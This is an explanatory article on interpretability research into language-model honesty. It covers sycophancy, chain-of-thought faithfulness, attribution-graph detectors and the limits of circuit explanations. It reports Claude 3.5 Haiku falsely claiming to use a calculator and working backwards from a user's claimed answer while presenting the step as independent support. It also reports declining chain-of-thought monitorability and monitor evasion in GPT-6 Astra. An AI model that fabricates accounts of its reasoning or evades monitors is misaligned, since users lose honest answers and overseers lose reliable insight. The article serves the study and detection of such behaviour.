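This result is less surprising given that Pandey deliberately chose the smallest training run that reliably changed behaviour and updated only a small set of added weights in the attention layers. Heavier training might alter the representation more. Ying and colleagues found that post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lying further from those of the other types of falsehood. They suggest that this may help explain why chat models are sycophantic.

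When behaviour improves and the signal persists, the most natural explanation is that training changed how the model uses information it already had. This is encouraging if the new connection between the signal and the reply holds in every situation, but the experiments don't test that. Pandey trained and tested the models with the same "Am I correct?" wording and did not include longer conversations. The improvement might not carry over to a user who objects repeatedly or mentions a wrong belief in passing.

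Anyone with access to the weights could also undo some of the improvement by removing the direction. In Llama 3.3, this would reverse about three-quarters of the drop in sycophancy (27 of 35.5 points).

The persistence of the heads doesn't show whether the earlier agreement was dishonest, because heads that respond to false claims would survive training whether or not they were active when the model gave in. A better test would use questions the model reliably answers correctly, select the cases where it still endorses a wrong opinion, and check whether its activations mark that opinion as false before it replies. Repeating the test after training would show whether the model had learned to detect more mistakes or to stop endorsing the ones it already detected.

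## Written reasoning that did not produce the answer

A model can also give a misleading account of how it reached an answer, even when the answer is right. Chat models often write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps can help produce the answer. For example, once the model has written "14 + 7 = 21", it can read the 21 from the text in later steps. But nothing in the architecture forces a written step to match the computation that produced it.

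*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) defines a chain of thought as *faithful* to the extent that its text represents the model's underlying thought process. Faithfulness is separate from correctness. A pupil's written working is faithful if it shows how they reached their answer, even if they made a mistake. It is unfaithful if they copied a neighbour's correct answer and made up the working.

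*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) showed that chains of thought can systematically misrepresent the real reason for an answer. One way to cause this was to reorder the options in a prompt's worked examples, which biased the model's answer to the next question. Even so, about a quarter of the papers surveyed in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) treat the chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. That paper recommends using causal methods such as patching to check the chain of thought against the model's internals.

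### Judging faithfulness from the text

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, divide unfaithful chains into two types:

- **Post-hoc reasoning:** the model constructs the steps to justify an answer that was already settled.
- **Spurious reasoning chains:** the steps look coherent but have no genuine causal connection to the question or the answer.

Two experts labelled nearly 1,200 chains from four models, on questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. About 42% of the unfaithful chains were post-hoc and 58% were spurious. The counts also show how loosely faithfulness is tied to correctness:

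| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The reasoning was unfaithful for nearly a quarter of the right answers and faithful for about half of the wrong ones. On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (88.6% against 75.3%), but a larger share of its reasoning chains was unfaithful (26% against 22%).

These labels have a serious weakness because the experts couldn't observe the models' internal reasoning. They looked instead for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, most often a skipped step. Their very close agreement shows only that they read these signs in the same way. A model may carry out a step internally but leave it out of its writing. For example, Haiku's one-word answer to the Dallas question doesn't mention Texas, although the Texas features helped to produce it.

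### Three calculations that lead to the same digit

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps with its internal computation. They gave the model three problems involving "floor" (rounding down to the nearest whole number) and told it to think step by step but be brief. In two of the problems, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and wanted to check it.

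| Problem | User's result | Haiku's key step | Haiku's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor(5 × √0.64) | 4 | √0.64 = 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| floor(5 × cos(23423)) | none given | cos(23423) ≈ −0.8939 | −5 | 3 |
| floor(5 × cos(23423)) | 4 | cos(23423) ≈ 0.8 | 4 | 3 |

The correct answers come from treating 23,423 as an angle in radians. Its cosine is about 0.755, and 5 × 0.755 is about 3.78, which rounds down to 3. In all three replies, the first digit after the decimal point is 8, so the researchers could trace how the model arrived at the same digit in three situations.

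For the square root, the graph matches the written step. Features for "64" and for taking a square root activate features for √64 = 8, which promote the digit "8".

When the user gave no result, Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contains no sign of a cosine calculation, and the model appears to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without regard for whether it is true.

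The researchers can't rule out a computation that their method missed. For example, the model may have learned that cosines tend to be close to 1 or −1. The cosine of a random angle is above 0.8 or below −0.8 about 41% of the time, although these values make up only a fifth of the possible range. An informed guess would therefore favour 8 or 9 as the first decimal digit.

The rest of this reply follows correctly from the guess. Multiplying −0.8939 by 5 gives −4.4695, which rounds down to −5. The invented number produced the final answer, but the model fabricated its account of where that number came from. The reply is hard to place in Shen and colleagues' taxonomy because the model hadn't settled on −5 in advance and the steps lead to it.

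### Working backwards from the user's answer

When the user claimed to have got 4, Haiku first wrote that the cosine lies between −1 and 1, and that the next steps would be to multiply by 5 and round down. By the time it had to write a value for the cosine, the text already contained both the user's 4 and the planned multiplication by 5.

According to the graph, the model used these two numbers to choose the cosine. Features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 activate features for 4/5 = 0.8, which promote the digit "8". The calculation ran in the opposite direction from the one Haiku wrote down:

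- As written: cos(23423) ≈ 0.8, then 5 × 0.8 = 4, then floor(4) = 4
- As computed: the result should be 4 and the next step multiplies by 5, so the cosine should be 4/5 = 0.8

Lindsey and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, and it is a clear case of what Shen and colleagues call post-hoc reasoning. The user had asked Haiku to check their calculation, but Haiku ended by returning the user's own number and telling them that this confirmed it.

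A reader would have had trouble spotting this, because the true cosine of 0.755 rounds to 0.8. The step looks like a reasonable approximation, and the final answer is wrong only because rounding down is so sensitive to the difference. (If the user had meant degrees, 4 would be the right answer, but the cosine would be about 0.92.)

### Testing the backward route

To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each of the five groups of features along the backward route, setting them to −5 times their normal activity. Without intervention, the model gave "8" a 67% probability of being the next token after "0.", and "9" a 13% probability. Each of the five interventions reduced the probability of "8" to 9% or less. In three of them, "4" became the most likely token, with a probability of 80% to 97%, possibly because the user's 4 was now influencing the output without the division by 5.

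Inhibiting a group also weakened the groups that come after it in the graph, which supports the order of the steps. But the interventions were strong, which limits what we can conclude from them.

Changing the user's claimed result is a better test because it leaves the model alone. If Haiku works backwards, its cosine should always be a fifth of the number the user gives:

| User's claimed result | Haiku's cosine | Haiku's answer |
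|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

The prediction holds in every case. An angle has only one cosine, so at least three of these values must be wrong. When the claimed result is 3, Haiku's final answer is right, but Haiku reached it by working backward in the same way, with an inaccurate cosine, so checking final answers would have missed this case.

Changing the user's result did not change Haiku's final answer for the square root. Haiku calculated 4, wrote that this differed from the user's result, recalculated and kept 4. In some replies it also wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect, although the recalculation gave the same result. A chain of thought can therefore be faithful about the arithmetic and still contain a false statement about the model's own work.

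Anyone who can prompt a model can run this kind of test without looking inside it. The test shows that the user's number controls the answer, and the graph explains how. The calculator reply has no such number to vary, so the evidence there is weaker and consists mainly of the absence of a visible calculation.

The experiments used artificial prompts, and the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find, whereas an auditor usually has a long reply to examine and no such guess. The graphs don't show why the model attends to the user's number, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features related to sycophancy or to using hints could be involved. The heads that carry a user's opinion in Llama 3.1 8B would be a natural place to look for something similar.

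Three prompts also can't show how common the problem is. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) used ordinary prompts and found a 7% rate of post-hoc rationalisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and far lower rates in newer models.

### Whether a false account of a calculation is a lie

Haiku's claim about a calculator is false, but not necessarily dishonest. A simpler example from Anthropic suggests another explanation. When Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one path in the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. The two paths then combine to give 95. When asked how it got this answer, Haiku described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the 1.

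The model gave that description after its answer, so the description can't have helped produce the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding. If so, the explanation accurately describes how a person would add the numbers, but the model gives it as a description of its own method.

The claim to have used a calculator could have a similar origin, since people who work out the cosine of a large number usually do use one. If so, the model is imitating them, and it may have no representation of its own method that could contradict the claim. Under the strict definition in *Truthful AI*, the claim is dishonest if the model doesn't believe it. The graph shows features for digits but nothing that represents whether the model used a tool, so it gives no evidence of whether the model believes the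 claim.

The backward calculation is more troubling, because the model chose a step to fit the user's answer and then presented that step as independent support. A model that can't compute a cosine can reasonably rely on the user's result, since the user's claim to have worked out the answer is some evidence that it is 4. But Haiku's reply concealed this reliance, which an honest reply would have disclosed. Nothing in the graph suggests, however, that the model represented the reply as misleading.

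### Detectors built from attribution graphs

Understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, according to Anthropic's 2025 summary. Reading graphs by hand is therefore impractical for chains of thought that run to thousands of words. An automatic detector would need to find a property of the graphs that distinguishes good reasoning from bad across many prompts.

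Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built the first detector of this kind. They replaced the MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and had the resulting model solve problems step by step. The detector works as follows:

1. For each written step, it builds an attribution graph and keeps only the most influential parts.
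2. It summarises the graph as a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly they influence the output and how densely they are connected.
3. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

The researchers used logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a standard set of maths word problems. A program labelled the steps in the logical and arithmetic expressions. A larger Llama model labelled the GSM8K steps, and people reviewed a substantial part of its labels. The score below is the probability that the detector ranks a wrong step as more suspicious than a right one, so random guessing would score 50%.

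| Problems | Best other method | Graph detector | Right steps flagged when it catches 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 62.6% | 70.2% | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors that simpler methods miss. Ordinary probes on the model's average activations scored only about 54% on arithmetic. But the detector would raise too many false alarms for most purposes. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, or about two in every 1,000, and to catch nearly all of the errors it would also have to flag about 790 correct steps in every 1,000. Zhao and colleagues also say the method takes too much computation for practical use, and present it as a way to study errors.

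The signs of error differed between tasks. A detector trained on arithmetic scored 57% on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 46% on logic, worse than chance. A detector trained on all three sets scored 65% on logic, 91% on arithmetic and 71% on GSM8K. So a single detector can learn several kinds of error if it has examples of each, but there is little reason to expect it to recognise a new kind.

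The researchers also used the detector to correct a mistake. In evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. The detector flagged the multiplication, and the graph for that step contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplying. When the researchers set this feature to zero and resumed from the same point, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that wasn't active enough. These two cases suggest that at least some of the features behind the detector's predictions cause errors, but they don't show how often such repairs would work.

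### Why an error detector doesn't detect fabrication

None of this measures faithfulness, because Zhao and colleagues trained the detector on whether steps were correct. The mistaken multiplication, for example, was wrong but as far as anyone can tell faithful, since the model wrote a multiplication and the graph indicates that it was multiplying.

Haiku's backward step could cause the opposite problem. A grader might well mark the statement that cos(23423) is approximately 0.8 as correct, and a detector trained on that label would learn to treat a fabricated step as good reasoning.

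The counts from *FaithCoT-Bench* show roughly how many mistakes would result from treating a wrong answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. A detector that flagged every chain ending in a wrong answer, and no others, would catch 204 of the 389 unfaithful chains (52%) and wrongly flag 189 of the 794 faithful ones (24%). These figures depend on the experts' labels, which have their own problems, but better labels are unlikely to make unfaithful reasoning coincide with wrong answers.

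*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bears a little more directly on faithfulness. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Models often answer wrongly even when the documents contain the necessary evidence. Guo and colleagues built graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three question sets that require combining several passages. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, and found similar patterns in Qwen3 8B.

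The graphs for right answers had longer paths and more connections than those for wrong answers, which were more fragmented and dominated by a few tokens. Right answers also involved more processing in the middle layers (roughly 8 to 18), where the model combines information from different tokens. In many wrong answers, the model seemed to rely on passages that matched the question only superficially, while the question itself had less and less influence.

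These graphs show whether the evidence influenced the answer, which matters when a reply cites its sources. But Guo and colleagues grouped the answers by correctness, using another language model as the judge. A correct answer therefore counts as a success even if the model ignored the documents, answered from memory, and then attributed the answer to the documents.

A classifier meant to detect unfaithful reasoning would need different labels. Researchers could get them by repeating the test with the user's claimed result on thousands of problems and labeling a chain unfaithful if its steps change to fit the user's number without acknowledging it. They could then train a graph classifier on those labels and test it on other kinds of unfaithful reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues suggested in 2025 that unfaithful reasoning might have general signatures. The poor transfer between logic and word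 problems is a reason to doubt that one signature will cover every case.

### Measuring faithfulness without looking inside

Some newer methods measure faithfulness directly but use only the text and the probabilities the model assigns to it. Wei and colleagues split the prompt and the chain of thought into units, usually sentences or steps. They remove one unit at a time and measure how this changes the probability of each later step. They then fit a simple model:

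log probability of a step ≈ constant + sum of the importance scores of the earlier units that are present

A unit of text has a high importance score for a step if removing the unit makes the step much less likely. In Haiku's case, removing the user's claim to have got 4 should make "0.8" less likely, which would show that the step depends on the claim. On GSM8K, the scores matched the behaviour of four open reasoning models 15–30% better than those of an earlier method that masks sentences. Importance scores describe how one piece of text affects another, but not the computation in between.

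Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare this kind of dependence with the logic of the chain. For each step, they identify a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then estimate how much the model relies on those steps and how much it relies on others. Their measure of unfaithfulness is

U = D₁ / D

where D is the total information that the model takes from earlier steps and D₁ is the part that comes from outside the logical support. If a chain takes 8 bits of information from earlier steps and 2 of those come from steps that shouldn't matter, U is 0.25.

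On math problems and questions that require several facts, less faithful answers consistently came with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions. Unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to correctness. These results fit the Haiku examples, where the model reasoned faithfully about a square root it could compute and made up steps for a cosine it couldn't. They also support the view that error detectors measure something other than unfaithfulness.

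However, this measure could miss what Haiku did with the user's number. It treats the whole question as legitimate support for every step, and the user's 4 is part of the question, so a step's dependence on the 4 would not count as hidden.

### Written reasoning in newer models

Models have changed a great deal since Claude 3.5 Haiku, and some newer ones can do more computation that leaves no trace in the text. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of maths problems, with various kinds of meaningless text added:

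| Added text | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Counting to 300 | 51% |
| Repeated dots | 50% |
| 300 words of "lorem ipsum" (placeholder Latin) | 51% |

The added words are unrelated to the problems, so the improvement of about 5 or 6 points in this experiment presumably comes from extra computation at the extra token positions. Someone who reads "lorem ipsum" learns nothing about how the model solved a problem. The result shows that useful reasoning can accompany text that has nothing to do with it, though it doesn't show that ordinary chains of thought are unfaithful.

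OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model card for Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Monitorability* is how well someone reading the chain of thought can detect behaviour that matters, such as an attempt to get around a restriction.

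Monitorability is related to faithfulness but isn't the same. A chain of thought can misdescribe a calculation and still reveal that the model is about to delete a file. It can also be accurate in every written step but leave out the fact the monitor needs. The decline in monitorability therefore doesn't measure how often Astra fabricates its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in seemingly unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

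The news site Forkast connects the decline to an architecture with *recurrent depth*, which usually means that a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token, so more of the computation happens between words. Forkast also reports that "controllability", a measure of the model's control over its own chain of thought, rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. If these reports are right, the text has become a weaker guide to how the model reached its answer, both because less of the computation has to happen in the text and because the model can shape the text more freely.

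A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers had already called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Checks on a model's internals become more important as its written reasoning becomes less informative. But Zhao and colleagues avoided advanced reasoning models because the models' search and backtracking would obscure the computation in a single step. Their detector still produced many false alarms on an 8-billion-parameter model solving school maths problems.

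## What a circuit explanation of one answer establishes

When Claude 3.5 Haiku credited a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy, features for recognising his name were suppressing its tendency to abstain. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited those features, and the model eventually abstained. A result like this could support three claims, from weakest to strongest:

- **Existence:** the model contains a mechanism by which recognising a name suppresses abstention.
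- **Cause:** this mechanism helped produce the answer about Karpathy.
- **Completeness:** this mechanism is the whole cause of that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it. They got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of the successes. One real case is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but nobody can use these selected cases to estimate how often a familiar name causes a confabulation.

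The Karpathy test also supports the causal claim, because the researchers changed features that were already active when the model gave its wrong answer. To make Haiku name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin, they added features that had been inactive, which shows what those features can do but not what they did in the original run.

Showing that an explanation is complete is much harder. On nearly every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues examined, the model used several mechanisms in parallel. When Haiku named Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one path ran from features for Jordan to basketball, while another promoted sports in general because the question contained the word "sport".

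### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, which is an approximate copy of the original language model. The largest set of features for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, where 0 would be a perfect copy. Even after researchers add back what the features miss, the copy may work differently from the original.

To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to an 18-layer test model and to its corrected copy, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single link than for a long chain of links.

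The choice of transcoder also changes the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each cover a single layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged these into features in the first layer, making the graph much easier to read. But in the single-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph misdescribes how the model works.

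The error nodes that stand for the missing part have no inputs, so a researcher who reaches one can't trace the computation further back. In one case, a user asked in scrambled spelling for a macro that searches for passwords, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the features behind the refusal.

By default, a graph also omits inactive features, and Haiku confabulates partly because its cannot-answer features are inactive. Someone who looked only at the graph for a confabulated answer could miss these features. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown names.

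The researchers also group features by hand, because single features are often narrower than the concept of interest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so they had to decide which features belonged together. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups and labels before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

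The labels can still be wrong. Even in two-digit addition, where the researchers could check every possible problem, they at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was specific to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They expect that labels such as "unknown entity" also group features with different roles.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) automate some of this work. They sort the texts that activate a feature by which earlier components contributed to the activation, so that a feature with several uses gets a description for each. A language model still writes the descriptions and can make mistakes.

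### Tracing attention

Attribution graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, which can hide the most interesting part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected the answer by determining where the model attended, which the graph takes as given.

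This limitation matters for sycophancy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a user's wrong opinion seems to redirect the heads that retrieve the answer. A standard graph would show that those heads retrieved hydrogen instead of helium, but not why they attended to hydrogen.

In principle, researchers can break attention down into features too. If features make up the residual stream at the current token and at an earlier one, the score that sets a head's attention between them is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

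score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i × b_j × w_ij

where a_i is the activity of feature i at the current token, b_j is the activity of feature j at the earlier token, and w_ij is how much that pair raises or lowers attention. The difficulty is the number of pairs. In the largest version for Haiku, an average of 235 features are active at each token, which gives about 55,000 pairs (235²) for one head and two tokens.

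In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs. In their work on persuasive passages, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a different method that also explains why an attention head attends where it does, at least for one kind of prompt.

### What interventions add

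When researchers test a graph on the original model, only some of the effects they see are informative. Suppose a graph indicates that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the word "Austin". If the researchers inhibit A, B will weaken almost automatically, because they calculated the link from A to B using the same fixed weights that now carry the change. When they apply the change up to B's own layer, the method guarantees that B will weaken.

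The real test is whether inhibiting A weakens C and makes "Austin" less likely. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. But they keep attention fixed during the intervention too, so the experiment won't show whether inhibiting A would normally make a head attend elsewhere.

They also typically try an intervention over several ranges of layers and use the range with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to find where a feature acts, but the largest effect will overstate the typical one.

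A strong push can also change the output through its size alone. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, roughly by dividing the vector by its length. If a researcher adds a push of length α at right angles to a vector of length R, later layers read the original information at a fraction of its usual size:

fraction = R / √(R² + α²)

The original information reaches the next layers at 89% of its usual size if the push is half as long as the vector, 71% if it is equally long and 45% if it is twice as long. Ferrando and colleagues steered at about twice the vector's length, so the original information would have reached those layers at less than half its usual size, whatever the push's direction. Weakening the information about the question this much might be enough on its own to make a model abstain.

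Backup components cause the opposite problem, because they can hide the role of a part that matters. In this invented example, the model answers "Basketball" if its total support is at least 3:

| | Route A | Route B | Total | Answers "Basketball"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes on | 4 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| A off | 0 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B off | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Someone who switched off only route A might conclude that it does nothing, although it supplied half the support. Measuring the total support instead of the final answer would reveal the mistake here, but not if route B became stronger whenever A was missing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this kind of compensation, called the "hydra effect". An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. Researchers can learn more by switching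 off likely backups too.

### Controls for interventions

Researchers can repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length to separate the effect of the push's direction from the effect of its size. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given feature's direction is typically about 1/√2,500, or 0.02. A random push therefore changes the model's activations by the same amount but hardly activates the feature. If random pushes cause just as many abstentions, the original result probably didn't depend on the feature's direction.

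A control with random directions can greatly change how a result is interpreted, as it did for the steering against doubt by Genadi and colleagues. But random directions can be too weak a baseline, because they may fall in dimensions the model barely uses, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. Directions for other real features, which Ferrando and colleagues used, make a fairer comparison.

Another control is to test pushes of several sizes, including some shorter than the activation vector, as Kumaran and colleagues and Kazei did with Gemma models. The strongest push that Kumaran and colleagues used was 6% of the activation vector's length, which by the formula above leaves the original information at 99.8% of its usual size.

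Researchers should also choose the features, layers and doses on one set of prompts and test them on another. Otherwise, they may pick a combination that happens to work only on the first set. Testing on new prompts also shows whether the mechanism extends beyond the case in which they found it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights as another control. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the large number of comparisons.

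The 2025 paper gives a similar demonstration using BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. A probe could still predict to some extent whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The random network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations depended on the words in each sentence, and that was presumably enough for the probe.

This control is especially important for probes and feature labels. It matters less for the feature swaps in the Dallas experiment, because a random network wouldn't produce the right capital.

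### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even with good controls, more than one explanation may fit the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, then combine the results.

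The researchers searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. They found 85 such circuits, each with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A circuit that works in isolation may not be what the full network relies on, so the researchers also used a stricter test that intervened on the network. They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing those neurons always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even this test didn't single out one explanation.

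The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but not significantly further beyond four functions. A language model learns vastly more tasks than that, so its components may allow fewer interpretations, but nobody can check by exhaustive search. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should show why.

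Explanations of a network can differ without conflicting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that circuits aren't the only way to model a network's internal mechanism. In the 1990s, researchers described recurrent networks as machines that move between a limited number of states. Such a description can be compatible with a circuit because it simplifies the network in a different way. The XOR explanations do conflict, because they have the same purpose and form but disagree about the steps or where they happen.

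In language models, part of the disagreement comes from how researchers search for circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the results are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were simple ones, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The researchers resampled the prompts 100 times, reworded them where possible and varied the settings of the search. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index:

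J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, J is 60/140, or 0.43. The study found that small changes in the prompts or settings could produce very different circuits. It recommends routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

Much of this instability comes from differences in a component's importance from prompt to prompt. This is a serious problem for claims about how a model handles a whole task, but a smaller one for an explanation of one answer. With one prompt and one comparison, researchers can calculate exactly how much a patch changes the output.

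The result still depends on the comparison, which is why Chen and colleagues found different attention heads for sycophancy than Pandey did. Researchers who claim that a component caused an answer should specify what they changed and what they replaced it with.

### What a partial explanation can predict

One response to non-uniqueness is that an explanation can be useful even if others also fit. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about a method that searches a network's activations for the part that matches a proposed algorithm. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that the method's interventions can activate dormant pathways, which play no part in the model's normal computation. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, arguing among other things that the resulting explanation can still be used to predict and control what the model does.

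Both points seem right, but they concern different claims. If an intervention works through a pathway that was dormant during the original answer, it gives a developer a way to control the model but doesn't explain that answer. Someone who wants to know why Haiku invented a paper needs to know which pathway was active when it did. They don't need to know every other influence, so an explanation can be incomplete and still answer their question.

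How well an explanation predicts new behaviour is a good test of whether it is complete enough. A useful prediction is about the model's output on a prompt, or under an intervention, that the researchers didn't use to build the explanation. They should state it in advance, and a plausible rival explanation should predict a different output. The swap from Texas to California comes close to this standard, since a simple association between Dallas and Austin wouldn't predict "Sacramento". The test in which Haiku's invented cosine followed the user's claimed result is another good example.

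Predictions can also show where an explanation stops being accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths that Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The path that estimates the size of the sum still gave a number in the nineties, and the last digit matched 9 + 9 = 18. If the model adds the remaining digit to itself, suppressing the 9 should have given 92 (6 + 6 = 12), but the model answered 91. Both results fit the account of two paths, but the second contradicts the idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

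They also checked the graphs' predictions more systematically on 20 prompts in the 18-layer model. They ablated every feature and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the graph ordered the effects perfectly. This is encouraging, although some of the agreement may come from direct links that the method nearly guarantees.

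A similar test for confabulation would use several hundred people whose names Haiku recognises, and questions about them that it can't answer. Before each reply, researchers would measure the known-answer features and predict whether the model will abstain or make something up. They could compare these predictions with ones based only on how often each name appears on the web. If the features predict better, the circuit explains more than models' general tendency to confabulate about famous people does. The researchers could then weaken those features on a new set of names and check whether confabulations become abstentions more often than when they weaken equally active but unrelated features. If they do, the causal claim would extend from the Karpathy example to a whole class of errors, even if the graphs for those errors still contained many error nodes.

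## From explained answers to an honest model

Suppose researchers have explained 20 of a model's truthful answers, each as convincingly as the Dallas example. It is tempting to conclude that the model is honest, but this inference depends on five premises:

1. The explanations are correct.
2. The same mechanism produces the model's other answers.
3. The mechanism responds to what the model takes to be true, not to something that usually accompanies truth, such as a familiar name.
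4. Nothing overrides the mechanism when a falsehood would pay.
5. Having such a mechanism is what being honest consists in.

Good interventions can show that a mechanism helped cause an answer, but rarely that it was the whole cause. Even if all 20 explanations were perfect, the other four premises would still be in doubt.

### How much 20 answers can rule out

A model can reach a true answer through a mechanism that has little to do with truth. For example, when a user claimed to have got an answer of 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from that number and happened to reach the right answer.

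Call this a bad mechanism, and suppose it produces a share p of the model's truthful answers. If researchers draw 20 truthful answers at random, the chance that none of them comes from the bad mechanism is (1 − p)^20. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So if all 20 explanations reveal a good mechanism, the researchers can be 95% confident that the bad one produces less than about 14% of truthful answers. It could still produce one in eight. Tighter limits take many more explanations:

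| Explained answers, none of them bad | Upper limit on the bad mechanism's share |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At the success rate that Lindsey and colleagues report, about one prompt in four, 299 explanations would take roughly 1,200 attempts.

These limits hold only for answers drawn at random, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own cases "undoubtedly a biased sample".

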